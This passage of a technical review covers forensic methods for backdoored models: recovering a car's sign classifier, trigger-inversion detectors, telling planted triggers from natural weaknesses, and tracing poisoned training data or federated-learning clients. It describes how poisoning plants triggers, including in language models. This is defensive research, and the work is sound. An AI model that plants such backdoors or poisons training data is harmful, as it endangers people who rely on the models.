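Oygenblik and colleagues use an invented case to show why recovering the model matters. A car's road-sign model keeps learning from new images, an attacker adds poisoned ones, and the car misreads a sign and crashes. Two investigators have the original model but not the one in the car. Bob uses AEVA, a backdoor test that needs only the model's outputs. Alice recovers the car's model with AiP and runs Neural Cleanse on it, which searches for an unusually small pattern that produces a particular label.

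The researchers simulated this with two networks, four kinds of trigger and poisoning rates of 6%, 10% and 16%. The target label was always "speed limit". AEVA missed every backdoor. Its highest anomaly index for that label was 2.572, below its threshold of 4.0. Neural Cleanse flagged "speed limit" in every poisoned model. It also flagged a wrong label in four of them, but the patterns for "speed limit" were much smaller, so Alice could tell which label was the target.

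The paper's table of results supports this overall finding, but some claims in the text are too strong. The text reports 32 correct detections, but only 24 of the models in the table are poisoned. The other eight are clean, and the table shows no alarms for them. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because at the 15% false-alarm rate that Cheng and colleagues found in one TrojAI round, eight clean models would all pass 27% of the time.

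AEVA was also 26 to 40 times slower than Neural Cleanse, according to the table, taking 41 to 58 hours per model compared with about an hour and a half. The text gives the difference as two orders of magnitude, or about 100 times. Adding the time AiP needed to recover the same kinds of model reduces the difference in the table to between 13 and 23 times, which is still a big advantage for Alice.

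The most important problem for a court is that many of the triggers hardly worked. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three poisoning rates.

| Trigger | ResNet-152 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.4% to 99.4% | 98.7% to 99.6% |
| Watermark | 79.2% to 88.1% | 90.1% to 91.2% |
| Pixel | 34.2% to 69.6% | 1.3% to 9.9% |
| Pattern | 6.1% to 12.9% | 3.6% to 10.0% |

In 7 of the 24 models, the trigger worked on fewer than 10% of the images that contained it. Neural Cleanse flagged these models anyway, perhaps because it had found another small pattern that worked better. In the most extreme case, the trigger worked 1.3% of the time, while the model misread 4.1% of ordinary images. If the car had been running that model, an ordinary error could explain the crash at least as well as the backdoor. Alice would have shown that somebody tampered with the model, but not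 that the tampering caused the crash.

Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that Alice could testify that the car will misbehave 98.1% of the time when the trigger is on a sign. But in their table, 98.1% is one model's clean accuracy, and that model's attack success rate is 98.7%. Confusing the two makes little difference for that model, but for the model with the weakest trigger, it would mean reporting 95.9% instead of 1.3%. It would be much safer for Alice to run photographs of the actual sign through the recovered model, with and without the suspicious mark, and report how often the output changed.

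### What can the answers alone reveal?

If nobody can recover the model, the investigator can work only from its outputs. Another black-box test may still work even though AEVA failed. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that needs only the label the model returns for each image, without its confidence, and a small set of clean images covering all the classes.

The program takes three clean images x₁, x₂ and x₃, say a stop sign, a warning sign and a yield sign. It then makes blends of them:

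x = x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁)

Varying a and b gives a flat map with the three original images at its corners. The program extends the map well beyond them, uses the model to label a grid of points, and colours each point by its label. In a clean model, the areas around the three images are fairly large. In a backdoored model, they shrink, and the area given the attacker's label tends to surround them. Su and colleagues think this happens because a backdoor creates a shortcut to that label, so that even a small change to an ordinary image can make the model give it.

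They measure the effect in two ways. One is the share of the map that has the same labels as the three images. The other is the Rényi entropy, which is low when a single label dominates:

H = log(Σ pₘ¹⁰) / (1 − 10)

Here pₘ is the share of the map with label m. Suppose a clean model labels 40% of the map "stop", 30% "warning", 20% "yield" and 10% "speed limit". The three images' labels cover 90% of the map, and H is 1.01. If a backdoored model labels 85% "speed limit" and 5% each of the others, the three images' labels cover 15%, and H falls to 0.18. If the trigger turns every class into one label, the largest area also suggests which label the attacker chose.

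Su and colleagues report better results than existing methods on seven kinds of attack, using four combinations of dataset and network. But an investigator would need some comparable clean models to know what value of H is normal. A single map with a grid of 100 by 100 points also takes 10,000 queries. The investigator would have to send the blended images to the model digitally, which the police at the junction probably couldn't do.

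An investigator may not know what kind of images the model expects, for instance when a seized device has an undocumented model sealed in a chip. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*, worked out a model's subject from its labels alone, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. They shifted, rotated and slightly disturbed the pictures, then measured how much of each ImageNet class received each of the model's labels. The model gave one label to 94% of the airliners, 92% of the wings and 84% of the warplanes, but also to 74% of the hammerhead sharks. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree, in which sharks are far from aircraft, so the method dropped the sharks and kept the aircraft, which matched the actual label, "airplane".

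Images chosen this way also help the investigator clone the model, which means training a new network to give the same answers. A clone trained on these images was 72.0% accurate, compared with 45.5% for one trained on images from a standard collection. The investigator can examine a clone's weights, but the clone probably won't have the original's backdoor, because the answers to ordinary images contain no information about the trigger. Finding no backdoor in a clone is therefore very weak evidence that the original had none.

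### Proving that it is the right model

An investigator who does get a copy has to show that it is the model that failed and that nobody has changed it since. Showing that nobody has changed it is fairly easy. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend the usual chain of custody, which means hashing and signing the weights and datasets and recording everyone who handles them. The same applies to a memory image, which is especially important to hash immediately because nobody can go back and copy the memory as it was at that moment.

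A hash can't show that the model was the one running when the failure happened. That requires a verifiable, timestamped link between the observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved data that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this model version attestation and describe it as a missing capability. An online service may report a version name with each answer, but an outsider usually can't check that the model behind the name has stayed the same.

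An accurate version name is not enough to identify a model that keeps learning, because its weights no longer match any release. The system could log a hash after each update. The hashes would show when the weights changed and could confirm that a recovered copy matched the model at a particular moment, but nobody can rebuild a model from its hash. Saving the weights themselves is more useful and often practical. The largest model in the AiP tests would take about 380 megabytes at the usual 4 bytes per weight, so a car could store one copy a day for a year in about 140 gigabytes.

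The log should also record whatever else an investigator would need for a replay. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list includes the random seed, the state of any tools and databases, and which of several models handled the request.

### What does EU law require companies to record?

The European Union's AI Act sets three relevant requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to reconstruct how the systems functioned. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned data and adversarial examples where appropriate. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act does not define a way to link a logged event to an exact model version.

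The duties on logging and robustness don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The start date for reporting incidents is less clear. The new regulation doesn't list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates instead. The bank's reading seems more plausible, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed.

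Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline for reporting one is normally 15 days, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 for critical infrastructure, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's guide. These deadlines are short for a forensic investigation, but the European Commission's *Article 73* page says the first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. It isn't clear whether this rule would require a provider to stop a model from learning, although further learning could destroy the evidence.

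For some systems, the regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to give it access to the system and to keep relevant data and documents. The office can fine companies that refuse. These powers cover systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

None of these duties would directly cover the car at the junction. The Act leaves motor vehicles mostly to their own approval rules, and only requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds to those rules. The investigator would have to rely on vehicle law, a court order or the manufacturer's cooperation to obtain the model.

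## How can a planted trigger be told apart from a weakness the model already had?

Suppose trigger inversion finds a small pattern that makes the car's model classify most stop signs as speed limit signs. The pattern may be a planted trigger, or it may exploit a natural weakness, an error the model learned from ordinary training. Some researchers call such a weakness a "natural backdoor" or "natural trojan". Trigger inversion can find either kind of pattern because it is so similar to making an adversarial patch.

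### Optimising patches against clean and poisoned models

Testers in the TrojAI programme measured how much clean and poisoned models differ in this respect. They used traffic-sign classifiers from the programme's eleventh round, in which a planted trigger was either a polygon on the sign or a filter over the image. For each attack, they picked a type of sign at random and optimised a patch to make the model give the same wrong answer for it across pictures. They also adapted the programme's image generator so that the pictures looked essentially like the models' training images.

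Some patches were in the top right corner of the background and measured 48, 32 or 16 pixels in a 256-by-256-pixel picture. Others covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of the sign. The smallest patches on the sign were the most similar to the planted polygons. The testers repeated each attack five times from different random starts.

The largest background patches nearly always worked, because the model treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. The smallest ones typically worked less than 20% of the time, and small patches on the sign worked somewhat more often. At every size and position, success rates were similar for clean and poisoned models, and on average slightly lower for the poisoned ones. The success rate of a typical patch is therefore almost useless for telling whether a model has a backdoor.

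A few small and medium patches on the sign had unusually high success rates, but only on the poisoned models. The testers examined the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on these models. When the attacked kind of sign had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as the trigger, and most of those also looked like it. When that kind of sign had no trigger, only 18% produced the same label as a trigger planted for another kind of sign. After the testers removed every patch that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, the clean and poisoned models looked alike.

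They concluded that natural weaknesses are milder than TrojAI's planted triggers, which the programme had built to work almost every time. They put the limit for small patches on the sign at 80%, but the sentence giving this limit can't be right as printed, because it applies the limit to patches that share a label with a planted trigger, the group where they had just found higher rates. They probably meant patches that don't share a label with a trigger. Even that is hard to reconcile with the 18%, which implies that most of the strong patches on trigger-free signs led to labels no trigger used, so the limit is best treated as approximate.

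The testers also replaced the optimised patches with black ones, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs. At the smallest patch size, noise and unfamiliar signs had success rates below 10% in almost all cases. Black patches sometimes did better, but optimised patches did best throughout. So if a small, plain sticker fools a model nearly every time, covering part of the sign is probably not the whole explanation.

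### How strong can a natural weakness be?

Other evidence suggests that a weakness the model already had can be much stronger than 80%. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded models (40 image classifiers, 14 text models and 2 models that analyse computer code) for patterns resembling 20 published backdoor attacks. They assumed that nobody had poisoned these models, which is plausible because half of the image classifiers came from the official site of the PyTorch software.

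Tao and colleagues found 315 natural weaknesses of this kind, with at least one in every model they tested. In one standard classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, covering 0.9% of the picture, produced the same wrong label for 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs. On 20 classifiers of very small pictures, the best patches worked 88% of the time on average. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the output for 90% of the test reviews.

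The TrojAI patches faced harder conditions because they had to work through simulated rain, fog and changes of position, on models that had gone through adversarial training. The patches by Tao and colleagues were purely digital, and the 88% is an average of each model's best result over several target labels. A real sticker that exploits a natural weakness would probably have a success rate closer to the TrojAI results. Still, no particular success rate proves that somebody planted a trigger.

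Tao and colleagues also tested where natural weaknesses come from. They optimised patterns against three classifiers at once and tried them on five others with different designs, all trained on the same dataset. Most of the patterns still worked over 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. This suggests that the weaknesses come mainly from the data. Another model trained on the same data will therefore often share them, so an investigator can help identify a natural weakness by trying the pattern on such a model.

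### Which clean models cause false alarms?

Natural weaknesses could explain why many detectors misjudge the same clean models. TrojAI's testers took each team's best entry and looked for clean models that at least half the teams had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three.

The testers then compared the training settings of the misjudged models with those of random groups of clean models. In the fourth round, the only setting that stood out was adversarial training, which was usually at its strongest in the misjudged models. In the fifth round, the misjudged models again tended to have had more adversarial training, and half of them had been trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. These patterns didn't appear in every round. The threshold for standing out also lets through about one irrelevant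 setting in 20 by chance, and the testers did not confirm that the misjudged models had natural weaknesses.

Some evidence supports the opposite view. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, report that the programme introduced adversarial training in its third round to suppress natural triggers, and that the scanner ABS then raised fewer false alarms than in the second round. This comparison is weak because other things also changed between those rounds. Adversarial training might also help some detectors and confuse others.

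Some scanners for language models also flag clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a scanner correctly identified three backdoored models but marked all five clean ones "suspicious", so someone would have had to review every clean model by hand.

### Comparing the trigger with the difference between two classes

Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY to sort natural triggers from planted ones after a scanner has found them, because scanners can also find triggers in clean models. In one clean TrojAI model, two of the made-up traffic signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. The scanner ABS found a trigger that made the model classify the first sign as the second, but this trigger was a rough copy of the second sign's symbol.

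EX-RAY tests whether a trigger relies on the same features that normally distinguish the two classes. For a trigger that turns "stop" into "speed limit", it works like this:

1. The program takes activations from a late layer for ordinary pictures of both signs. It looks for the smallest set of units whose activations can be swapped between the two signs so that each gets the other's label. The result is a mask M₁ with a value from 0 to 1 for each unit, where 1 means a complete swap.
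2. It finds a second mask, M₂, in the same way for stop signs with and without the trigger.
3. It measures how much the two masks overlap:

overlap = Σ min(M₁, M₂) / min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

Suppose the layer has five units and M₁ is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0.5). If M₂ is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), the overlap is 2/2 = 100%, and the trigger looks natural. If M₂ is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0.5), the overlap is 0.5/2.5 = 20%, and the trigger looks planted. The swap has to work in both directions because a pattern can change the answer by suppressing stop sign features or adding speed limit sign features.

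In the second TrojAI round, ABS flagged 254 of 276 models with polygon triggers and 218 of 552 clean models. With EX-RAY added, it flagged 198 of the models with triggers and 19 of the clean ones. Across all the tests, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but also up to 30% of the correct detections.

However, EX-RAY classifies individual patterns, and a backdoored model can contain natural ones too. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Isolate Trigger* that when Neural Cleanse searched face-recognition models for a planted trigger, it tended to produce the target person's face instead. EX-RAY would presumably classify that face as natural, even though the model has a backdoor. It might also wrongly classify an adversarial sticker as planted, because an optimised pattern doesn't have to contain anything that belongs on a speed limit sign.

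### Can adversarial examples expose a backdoor?

If a backdoor makes one label unusually easy to reach, adversarial examples for that label might reveal the trigger. *Adversarial examples are useful too!* (Borji, 2020) tested this idea on classifiers of handwritten digits. In one experiment, Borji added a small C-shaped patch to 2,000 pictures of the digit 8, labelled them "9" and fine-tuned a clean model on them. Borji then made adversarial examples for every digit using the backdoored model, averaged those that it assigned to each digit, and did the same with the clean model.

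The average picture for "9" was bright in the top right corner, where the patch had been, in the backdoored model but not in the clean one. When the patch had been in random places, C shapes appeared all over the average picture. Faint triggers, such as doubling the brightness of the digit, were much harder to see, but those backdoors hardly worked. Borji used only simple digits and notes that photographs would need further work.

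*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that a clean model's adversarial examples are spread evenly over the wrong labels, while those of a backdoored model behave like pictures with the trigger. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also reports that adversarial examples and pictures with the trigger produce similar activations in a backdoored model.

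But when Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) optimised pictures to get any wrong answer from backdoored models, in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, the attacker's label was among the least common results. For one backdoor, only 1.03% of the pictures received it. They argue that such an attack takes the shortest route to a wrong answer, which for most pictures doesn't involve the backdoor. Adversarial examples that cluster on one label are therefore some reason to suspect a backdoor, but an even spread doesn't rule one out.

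Abad and colleagues also estimate a backdoor's direction in the activations. They use the same subtraction of averages as Mahmoud and colleagues, but compare pictures with and without the trigger instead of good and bad behaviour. In one model, they moved the activations of clean pictures along this direction. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the usual distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. An investigator who has recovered a trigger could use this method to check whether the sticker from the junction acts through the same mechanism. The check needs a control, because any picture that the model labels "speed limit" must move the activations towards that label somehow. Genuine speed limit signs would be a sensible control, though no experiment supports this suggestion.

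### Accidental triggers in language models

Planted triggers are even harder to tell apart from existing weaknesses in text. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a program tried the tokens in a model's vocabulary as possible triggers and ranked them by how often they produced the payload. Many tokens that nobody had planted worked well because they acted as general-purpose adversarial prompts. The planted trigger ranked only 23rd in one model and 345th in another. *ToxScreen* recommends using the success rate only to choose candidates, then using a measure of curvature to separate planted triggers from the rest.

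The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave a similar result. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers for 100 harmful outputs in a language model and told entrants what the outputs were. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that prompts that produced the outputs were much easier to find than the planted triggers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best entries scored about 0.16 for similarity to the real triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.14 for random guesses. A prompt that produces a harmful output is therefore very weak evidence of what trigger an attacker planted, or even that there was an attacker.

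### Measuring natural weaknesses from ordinary errors

TrojAI's testers also looked for natural weaknesses without searching for a trigger. Their example is a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field nearby and military bases rarely do, so the model learns to associate soccer fields with schools. It may then mistake a base that has a soccer field for a school, and someone who knew this could hide a base by building a soccer field near it.

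To measure such a weakness, the testers compare error rates within one true class y. M is 1 if the model makes an error and 0 otherwise, and Z is an attribute such as the presence of a field. The effect of changing Z from z′ to z is

effect = E[M | Z = z, Y = y] − E[M | Z = z′, Y = y]

This is the rise in the error rate when the attribute changes and the class stays the same. It measures cause and effect only if Z is independent of the picture's other attributes, which is a strong assumption. To allow for chance, the testers divide the difference by its standard error:

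S = (p − p′) / √( p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here p is the error rate among n pictures with the attribute, p′ is the rate among n′ pictures without it, and p̄ is the rate for both groups together. Suppose the model is wrong on 200 of 400 pictures of bases with a field and 320 of 1,600 pictures of bases without one. The error rates are 50% and 20%, and S is 12.2, which is far too high to be a coincidence. With the same rates but only 10 and 40 pictures, S would be 1.9, which could be a coincidence.

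The testers applied this to a model that sorts satellite images into about 60 classes with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the score for the hour of the day reached a magnitude of 14.3 when they compared pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all others. However, they had tried many time windows and kept the one with the most extreme result, which inflates the score. The hour may also be related to the place, since the score for location was high too. They left it to later work to determine whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

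An investigator could use the same formula for stickers. If the manufacturer has many recordings of stop signs with harmless stickers, the investigator could compare the model's error rates on signs with and without stickers to see whether it has a general problem with stickers.

### Which explanation fits the stop sign?

Suppose the investigator has the sticker, the model that failed and its training data. The table lists five tests and the results to expect under each explanation.

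| Test | Planted backdoor | Adversarial sticker | Natural weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the sticker on many stop signs | Usually works almost every time | Works from some positions | Varies widely |
| Use a plain copy of the same size and colour | Works if the trigger is that simple | Mostly fails | Works if the size or colour causes the error |
| Show the sticker to clean reference models | Fails | Works less well or fails | Often works |
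| Examine the weight difference | May contain a mark | Contains no mark of the attack | Contains no mark of tampering |
| Search the training data | May contain stop signs with this sticker labelled "speed limit" | Contains nothing relevant | May contain a misleading pattern with correct labels |

Experiments support several of these entries separately, but no study seems to have run all five tests on models where the answer was already known, so the case for combining them rests on reasoning.

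The success rate is the weakest of the five signs. A rate close to 100% is slight evidence of a backdoor, because attackers usually want a reliable trigger. But the patches by Tao and colleagues came close to 100% on clean models, and some of the backdoors that Oygenblik and colleagues planted hardly worked.

Testing a plain copy of a sticker helps to tell a backdoor trigger from an adversarial sticker. An adversarial sticker depends on its exact optimised pattern, and in the TrojAI experiment small patches without such a pattern rarely worked. If a blank yellow note fools the model as reliably as the original sticker, the original's effect probably doesn't come from optimisation. If the blank note fails, that is weaker evidence against a backdoor, because an attacker can also choose a detailed picture as the trigger.

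Comparison with the reference models is probably the most useful test. When Abad and colleagues tested clean models on pictures containing their planted triggers, the models gave the attacker's label no more often than chance, about 10% of the time with ten labels and 1% with a hundred. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, natural weaknesses usually carried over to other models. So if several clean models also classify the sign as a speed limit sign, a planted backdoor is unlikely to be the cause. The sticker may instead exploit a natural weakness, or it may be an adversarial sticker that transfers well between models.

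If only the suspect model makes the error, a natural weakness is less likely, but the sticker could still be a trigger or an adversarial pattern optimised for this model. Adversarial patterns often fail on other systems, and these failures are hard to predict. In the car tests by Wang and colleagues, one of the two successful combinations used an attack whose original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%.

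Reference models trained on the same poisoned data as the suspect will learn the same backdoor, so it will look like a natural weakness. If they are trained on completely different data, they may lack a natural weakness that the suspect got from the original dataset, and that weakness will look like a backdoor. One solution would be to train some models on the original data and others on the same data without any stickered stop signs. If only the models trained on the full data make the error, the stickered pictures caused it, and the investigator can check how those pictures were labeled. Nobody appears to have tested this on a real case, and it would require several training runs.

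A mark in the difference in weights between two versions of the model would be evidence for a backdoor. But natural weaknesses are also stored in the weights, and the methods for image models must be trained on dozens of labelled models to recognise a backdoor. Testing archived versions of the model on the same recorded frames may be more practical. If the error first appears after a particular update, that update's data and code are worth checking, though an update can also introduce a natural weakness without any tampering.

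Mislabelled training pictures containing the trigger would be the strongest evidence that the model learned a backdoor from its data. Correctly labelled pictures containing the trigger prove little. For example, a few hundred stop signs with yellow notes are harmless if they are labelled "stop". *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows that public image collections already contain many pictures in which two objects appear together, and that relabelling them is enough to turn one of the objects into a trigger. Finding no poisoned pictures is weaker evidence that nothing was planted, because an attacker may have edited the weights directly or deleted the pictures after training.

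Suppose the sticker is a plain yellow note that fools the suspect model on 95% of stop signs. A blank copy works equally well, and neither fools any of ten other models trained on carefully checked data. A backdoor would then be the best explanation, even without the poisoned pictures as evidence. If the sticker instead has an intricate pattern, works on 60% of signs and fails when blurred slightly, it would more likely be an adversarial sticker.

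### Why the model can't reveal intent

Strong evidence of a backdoor doesn't prove that anyone planted it on purpose. Training uses only the pictures and their labels, so the reason for a wrong label doesn't affect the model. If careless annotators had applied the label "speed limit" to 300 pictures of stop signs with yellow notes on them, the model would have the same weights as if an attacker had chosen those labels.

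The person who put up the sticker may not have known about the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues tested whether everyday accessories could accidentally activate their physical backdoors. The accessories often activated the bandana backdoors but rarely the sunglasses ones. Three people in the ordinary training photographs wore glasses, so the models had learned to tell glasses from the sunglasses trigger. An attacker who left out such examples could create a backdoor that a stranger's harmless note sets off.

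Conversely, someone can deliberately exploit a natural weakness and leave no trace in the model, as in the example of the base with a soccer field. To establish intent, an investigator needs evidence about people, such as messages, records of who changed the data, or a computer containing the program that designed the sticker.

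## Can poisoned data be traced to its source?

If other tests suggest that the car's model contains a backdoor, the training data may show how the model learned it. For example, 300 pictures of stop signs with yellow sticky notes, all labelled "speed limit", would probably explain the backdoor, and the investigator could then ask who supplied them. Such pictures are fairly easy to find if somebody kept the sticky note and it is visible in them, but much harder if the note is gone or the attacker altered the pictures in a way that people can't see.

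### Looking for unusual examples

The first methods for finding poisoned examples were filters that developers could apply to their training data before releasing a model. These filters used the trained network's activations. A speed limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow note may have the same label, but the network assigns that label based on different features, so the activations in a late layer often differ.

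Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues published in 2018, takes all the training pictures with one label and splits them into two groups with similar activations. If one group is much smaller than the other, it may be the poison. Tran, Li and Madry published spectral signatures in the same year. Their method gives each picture x a score:

score(x) = ((h(x) − μ) · v)²

Here h(x) contains the picture's activations, and μ is the average of h(x) over all pictures with the same label. The vector v is the direction in which the activations vary most, the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are h(x) − μ. Poisoned pictures tend to differ from the others in the same way, so v often points towards them.

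Suppose ten pictures are labeled "speed limit" and each has only two activations. Four clean pictures have activations (0, 1), four have (0, −1), and two poisoned ones have (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and the activations vary most along the first axis, so v is (1, 0). Each clean picture scores 1 and each poisoned one scores 16. The developer would remove the pictures with the highest scores and train the network again.

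These filters find unusual examples, but they don't show which ones caused a particular failure. A clean image can be unusual, and a model may contain several backdoors, only one of which caused the crash.

### Starting from one failure

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from a single input that the model got wrong. The investigator needs that exact input, the model, the training procedure and all the training data. The method assumes that the attacker altered only the data, and at most half of it. It works by discarding innocent examples:

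1. For every training example, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, as if the correct answer were an equal probability for every label. This shows roughly how the weights would change if the model forgot the example.
2. It splits the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. For each cluster, it fine-tunes a copy of the model to "unlearn" that cluster. The copy learns to give every label the same probability for examples in the cluster, and to keep its usual answers for all the others.
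4. It gives each copy the input that caused the failure. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, the cluster is innocent and the program discards it.
5. It repeats the process on the remaining examples until it can't discard any more. Those that remain are the suspected poison.

The test in step 4 is

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

where xₐ is the recorded input, yₐ is the wrong label, F is the original model, F⁻ is the copy and ℓ is the loss for the wrong label. (The sentence that introduces this test in the paper has it backwards, but the formula agrees with the results.) In one experiment with small photographs, the original loss averaged 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong label. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, or about 98%, because poison then made up a larger share of what the model still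 knew. Unlearning a poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91, or about 0.1%.

Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 misclassified inputs for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged. The table compares the method with spectral signatures on the five combinations that used a trigger.

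| Trigger and data | Spectral signatures: precision / recall | Poison Forensics: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, small photographs | 95.3% / 92.4% | 99.5% / 98.9% |
| Yellow square, ImageNet photographs | 96.0% / 93.7% | 99.1% / 99.1% |
| Optimised patch, faces | 93.1% / 89.8% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| Real eyeglasses, faces | 43.2% / 67.4% | 99.5% / 97.1% |
| Altered file properties, malware | 2.1% / 15.1% | 99.2% / 98.2% |

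The other four combinations had no trigger. The attacker slightly changed correctly labelled training pictures so that the model would misclassify one particular, unaltered picture. Across all nine combinations, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. With the eyeglasses, the poisoned pictures that the method missed had little effect on the attack. Removing them from the training data lowered the attack success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of poisoned pictures chosen at random.

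Even at this precision, the method flags some clean examples. In the first row of the table, about 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures were poisoned, so the method would also have flagged roughly 25 clean ones. A supplier who contributed a handful of flagged pictures may therefore have done nothing wrong.

Attackers who knew how Poison Forensics works had trouble evading it without weakening their attack. When Shan and colleagues moved the poisoned faces closer to clean ones, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, but the method's precision was still 95.9%. They also tried triggers that work only on certain kinds of picture (a sticker might affect only stop signs, for example). These triggers defeat filters based on activations, but they lowered the precision and recall of Poison Forensics by less than 4%.

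### Could the method mistake an adversarial sticker for poison?

If the car's model misread an adversarial sticker, there is no poison for the method to find. Shan and colleagues argue that an adversarial example depends on fine details of the trained model. Unlearning either of the first two clusters should disturb those details and make the error less likely. The program then can't discard either cluster, so it stops and reports that poisoning didn't cause the error.

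The tests covered four ways of making adversarial examples on five datasets, with 100 examples for each combination, or 2,000 in all. They also included 100 ordinary errors per dataset. The method didn't attribute any of them to poisoning.

This is good evidence for the four kinds of attack that Shan and colleagues tested, but all four make small digital changes to one particular input, and none involves a physical object. A sticker optimised for many views might still work after unlearning, since the printed sign borders made by Ji and colleagues often fooled other networks too. The program would then discard clusters of clean data and could eventually misidentify whatever clean data remained as the poison. The investigator should therefore also test the sticker on clean reference models.

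A natural weakness could cause a similar problem. The method might correctly trace the error to the unpoisoned images that caused it, but those images wouldn't be evidence of an attack.

The trace also depends on one recorded input, while the mathematical argument for the method is about the average loss over all inputs that would set off the backdoor. That argument also relies on simplifying assumptions that deep networks don't satisfy. Shan and colleagues respond that a single input was enough in their experiments. But Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found that the method did much worse when some labels had far more training examples than others. They poisoned 10% of a set of 20,431 pictures, using a common label as the target. Poison Forensics flagged all the poisoned pictures but also 18.9% of the clean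 ones, so about 63% of the pictures it flagged were clean.

### When many parties train one model

Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics for federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. A carmaker could use federated learning to let each car learn from its own camera. In every round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, the resulting change in the weights. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the model. Because the server never sees the training pictures, an investigator has to trace the poison through the updates.

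FLForensics estimates how much each client contributed to the error. For client i, the score is

sᵢ = −Σ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢ,ₜ

where x is the misclassified input, y is the wrong label, wₜ is the model in round t, gᵢ,ₜ is the client's update and αₜ is the step size. The sum runs over the rounds that the server saved. Suppose that in one round the gradient is (2, −1), the update is (−3, 2) and the step size is 0.1. The contribution is −0.1 × (−6 − 2) = 0.8, so this update lowered the loss for the wrong label by about 0.8.

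A high score doesn't prove that a client is an attacker, because an honest car that has seen many speed limit signs also makes the model more likely to answer "speed limit", whatever is in the picture. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, s′, for a picture of random noise with the same label. It groups clients with similar scores into clusters and clears the clusters whose average s isn't positive. It then flags a remaining cluster as attackers if its ratio s′/s is lower than the ratio for all the remaining clusters together. Suppose the attackers average s = 8 and s′ = 1, honest clients with many speed limit signs average s = 6 and s′ = 7, and the other honest clients average −1 on both. FLForensics clears the last group first. If the other two clusters are equally large, their combined ratio is (1 + 7)/(8 + 6) = 0.57. The attackers' ratio is 0.13, so FLForensics flags them, and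 it clears the honest clients, whose ratio is 1.17.

Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on five datasets, with 100 clients in most tests and a fifth of them malicious. FLForensics classified between 95% and 100% of the clients correctly. It wrongly flagged no honest clients in 12 of the 15 tests and between one and three in each of the others. With only the first score, it wrongly flagged 9 or 10 of the 80 honest clients in each test on the small photographs, which supports the concern about relying on a single input. FLForensics can also treat each example in an ordinary training set as a client. Used this way, it flagged 0.8% of the clean pictures in the set where Poison Forensics flagged 18.9%.

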